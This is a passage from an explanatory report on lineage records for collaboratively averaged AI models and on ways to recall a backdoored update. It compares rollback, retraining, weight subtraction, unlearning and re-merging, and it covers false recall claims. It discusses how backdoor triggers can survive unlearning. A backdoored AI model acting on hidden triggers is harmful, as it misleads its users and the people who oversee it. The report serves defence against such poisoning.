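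*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition best known for labels that record the origin of photos and videos, treats a model's inputs as ingredients and allows several of them. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are its base model and dataset, and a checkpoint's can include the previous checkpoint. An averaged model's ingredients could include every update. However, the guidance doesn't yet cover ensembles, in which several models work together, and it gives no procedure for averaging.

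*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, comes closest to what a network would need. It runs each stage of a model's development in a trusted execution environment and signs a statement about that stage. The statement contains the digest of the statement for every input that passed verification, so it can have any number of parents. Atlas can also keep a separate Merkle tree for each stage and place the root of one tree inside the next, which shortens checks over a long history.

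The Atlas prototype was tested on fine-tuning two models and added less than 8 percent to training time. Neither test involved averaging updates from strangers. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the public log's operators are honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Atlas would therefore be more convincing for the averaging step, which a few validators would run in data centres, than for training on miners' own machines.

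| Format | Can it express many parents? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Yes, as a list | Formats in use; attested averaging only proposed |
| IETF draft | No, each statement has one predecessor | Proposed |
| C2PA | Yes, as ingredients | Published guidance, with none yet for ensembles |
| Atlas | Yes, through the digest of each input's statement | Demonstrated on fine-tuning |

### Recalling a harmful contribution

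If somebody finds a backdoor in an update from round 3,000, the lineage record identifies the key that signed the update and every later model that descends from it. On an averaging network, that means every model since round 3,000. The record is more useful where people merge separate models, because only some of the merged models will descend from the bad one. For example, if one of the three sources of the merged candidate on Subnet 120 were recalled, only a lineage record would connect the candidate to that source.

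Once the affected models are found, the most reliable repair is to roll back to a model from before the bad update. If the discovery comes 500 rounds later, the network loses just over a week of training. Repeating those rounds without the attacker would take another week and at least 22,500 hours of B200 chip time, counting only accepted miners. If the bad update came in the first round, the network would have to repeat the whole run of about 80 days.

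Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints that a rollback could use, and Gensyn saved OPEN-1B every 100 steps. If the nearest checkpoint is older than the last clean round, the network can start from that checkpoint and apply the combined updates from each later round, up to and including the last clean one. The earlier Gauntlet run let participants who joined late catch up this way, which required little data because each combined update contained only a direction for each weight.

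Subtracting a bad update from the combined model can leave the weights further from their right values, because later miners trained from a model that contained the bad update and their updates partly respond to it. Suppose a weight should be 0 and the bad update moves it to 1. If each later round halves the error, the weight is at 0.125 after three rounds. Subtracting 1 then leaves it at −0.875, seven times as far from the right value as before. With the averaging rule, replaying all the stored updates without the bad one gives the same weights as subtracting it, provided that the scaling and the divisor stay the same.

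A backdoor may behave differently, since ordinary text doesn't trigger it and honest training may not change it. Subtraction might then remove most of it, but nobody can know this in advance.

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular data or behaviour without retraining from the start. The network could, for example, briefly train the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with correct answers. This takes far less computation than repeating 500 rounds, but it gives weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone. Tests can show that the known trigger no longer works, but a similar phrase might still set off the backdoor, as it did with Lelle's adapters. If the network has identified a malicious update but not its trigger, it can't test whether unlearning worked.

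| Response | Cost after 500 rounds | Evidence that the bad update is gone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Loss of about a week's progress | The digest matches a certified earlier model | Routine after technical failures; proposed for recalls |
| Rollback and retraining | Another week of training | New records list every update used | Demonstrated in ordinary training; proposed for recalls |
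| Subtraction | A little arithmetic | The calculation is repeatable, but its effect is uncertain | Proposed |
| Unlearning | Usually a short period of training | Tests on known triggers only | Demonstrated in research; proposed for these networks |
| Merging again without the bad model | Minutes or hours | The merge is repeatable from the remaining files | Possible with existing tools |

The last option applies only if participants trained their models or adapters separately. The network can then leave out the bad contribution and merge the rest, which gives exactly the model it would have had without that contribution. This no longer works once participants start training from earlier merged models.

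None of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded, quantized or fine-tuned. The network can publish a signed recall notice, and users' software can check a model's ancestors for the recalled digest before loading the model. This check would miss a copy without a lineage record, so cautious users would need software that rejects such copies too.

A miner could also abuse recall notices by falsely claiming that a rival's update contains a backdoor, to get the rival's work thrown out. The network should require each notice to include signatures from a threshold number of validators and a test that others can repeat. If the backdoor has a known trigger, those repeating the test can compare how the model responds to it before and after the round in which the update entered. That comparison covers all the updates in the round, so they also have to compute the average without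 the accused update and see whether the backdoor disappears.
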